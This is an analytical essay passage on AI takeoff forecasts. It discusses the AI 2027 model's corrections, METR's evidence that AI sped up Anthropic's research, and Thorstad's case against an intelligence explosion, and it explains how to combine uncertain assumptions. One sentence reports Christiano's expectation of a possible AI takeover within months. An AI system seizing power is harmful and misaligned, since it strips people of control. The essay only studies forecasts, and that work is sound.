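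Forecasters can easily make an assumption without noticing it. The model behind *AI 2027* treated further gains in software efficiency as no harder than earlier ones. "We didn't realize this implicit assumption", the forecasters wrote when they corrected it. That correction and a lower estimate of the help from early AI systems moved the forecast date of full coding automation about two years later, out of a total shift of about five years. In August 2026 they added another missing step, which is that a laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

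A rival model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), avoids the question of taste by treating coding and research judgement as one skill. Its author therefore uses it only to forecast when automation will arrive, and makes no claim about the speed of takeoff afterwards.

### A test of the model in November 2026

New evidence soon made the August forecast out of date. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published its findings on November 5. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

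Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expected such a system in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

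Keeping only the futures that match the observation makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its settings are wrong. But the observed outcome had a 4% chance under the model, which is also a reason to doubt the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for structural faults and reached no strong conclusions. Their dates moved later when they added a second observation, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considered the same evidence and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

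Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, also wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

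The finding supports the assumption about improvement more directly than any earlier evidence does, because a company made faster progress without faster growth in training compute. But it covers one company over about a year and measures progress by benchmark scores, so it is much weaker evidence about transfer or about how long the acceleration will last.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

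Thorstad's paper centres on how long growth can last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would take a long period of accelerating growth, which he thinks is so implausible before any evidence is considered that the claim needs unusually strong support.

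His other reasons concern growth in general. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Energy, capital and the laws of physics set further limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

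Thorstad then examines two well-known defences of the explosion. Chalmers claims that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer that is 10% more intelligent can build a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, the gains compound without end. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

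The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the first generation improves by 10% and each later gain is 90% of the one before. Then the total can never exceed 2.65 times the starting level, however many generations follow. If each gain is 99% of the one before, the limit is about 17,000 times. Thorstad is right that a small decline compounds, but his general examples don't show whether the decline in AI research is closer to 10% per generation or to 1%.

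Bostrom gives a more explicit model. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = effort / recalcitrance.

If AI does the work, effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*. The growth rate is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, 18 months in his example. He justifies the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law and better software, which he takes to have doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

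Thorstad answers that research effort was far from constant. The amount needed to double hardware capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that intelligence doubles whenever hardware capacity does.

The eighteenfold increase weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and a doubling at the end of that period added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. The research needed per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his equation still gives an explosion. But if every doubling of hardware adds only one equal step of intelligence, each step takes more research than the last, and growth eventually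 slows. Thorstad's reply therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

That claim is hard to test without a natural unit of intelligence. Linear growth in chess ratings, for example, is also exponential growth in expected odds, because every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though it covers mainly programming and similar tasks. Estimates of the returns to research partly avoid the problem by measuring how much faster research goes with better AI, and they already include diminishing returns. These estimates suggest that an explosion is possible but far from certain.

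The bottleneck argument also has a gap, because the tenfold limit holds only if the algorithm's other parts stay the same. Researchers sometimes replace the whole algorithm and remove the slow part. For example, unlike the LSTM, the transformer doesn't have to process its training text one word at a time. Bottlenecks in chip factories and drug trials are harder to avoid this way.

Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Byrnes tries to supply some by arguing that intelligence has a simple core, although his argument depends heavily on his interpretation of the brain.

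Recent forecasts also claim less than the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks. Some writers he cites have in mind machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if it exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. An intelligence explosion could end too early to meet Thorstad's standard and still produce superintelligence by this definition.

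### Who has to prove what

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, which amounts to giving their claim a low starting probability. Suppose someone starts at 5%. Evidence that is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming raises this to about 14%, and evidence that is ten times as likely raises it to about 34%. Readers of METR's report can't see the material that would show how strong the evidence is, so they could start from the same probability and reach quite different conclusions.

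Someone who predicts a slow takeoff also needs premises about algorithms. The main one is that nobody will soon find a far more efficient learning method. Others are that weaker versions of each ability will appear well before the strong ones, and that research won't speed up enough to compress the whole sequence into months. Large jumps were rare in past technologies, which moderately supports the first premise. Thorstad suggests that present algorithms may already be close to the best achievable, but language models need far more text than a child does, which is evidence against this, at least for learning from data.

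Continuity and slowness also have to be argued separately, because progress can pass through every intermediate level and still be fast if it spends only weeks at each. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. He long defended a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026, Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

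Neither side is entitled to treat its view as the default, because "the trend will continue" and "growth always levels off" are both predictions about algorithms, and history contains examples of each. It seems fairer to ask everyone to state their assumption, give evidence for it, and name an observation that would change their mind.

The standard can reasonably differ between belief and action. Thorstad argues that without an explosion there is less reason to act urgently, since later generations will know more about the problem. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it works only if everything happens in 2027. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance can agree with Thorstad that it probably won't happen and still take precautions against it.

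### Multiplying many probabilities

A list of six assumptions invites the reader to multiply. If each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true appears to be 0.7^6, or about 12%. That calculation is correct only if learning that one assumption is true tells us nothing about the others. In general, the probability is

*P*(1) × *P*(2 given 1) × *P*(3 given 1 and 2) × …

and each later factor should take account of the earlier ones.

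The difference can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence has a simple core, and that each of the six assumptions has a 95% chance of being true if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each assumption then has a 70% chance overall. The chance that all six are true is 74% if there is a simple core and less than 1% if there isn't, which averages to 37%. That is about three times the 12% we would get by multiplying the six 70% chances together.

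The AI Futures Project builds such connections into its simulations. The feedback from research taste is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027. But Kokotajlo isn't sure that takeoff is faster when superhuman coding arrives early. He suspects that a late arrival might bring a faster takeoff, because of the hardware overhang.

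A list of assumptions also describes only one route. Scaled-up language models, a brain-like algorithm and emulated brains could each lead to a takeoff, and each depends on different assumptions. If the three routes were independent and each had a 12% chance of leading to a takeoff, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 32%. They aren't independent, since a shortage of compute or a ban would affect all three, so the combined chance would be lower.

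A sceptic can make almost any prediction look improbable by splitting one assumption into ten and giving each part 80%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. But people who find a detailed story convincing often make the opposite mistake and give every step too high a probability. They also leave steps out, as the AI Futures Project did with retraining. Halstead allows for steps nobody has thought of by giving a 25% chance that going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts must take at least six months, whatever the simulation gives.
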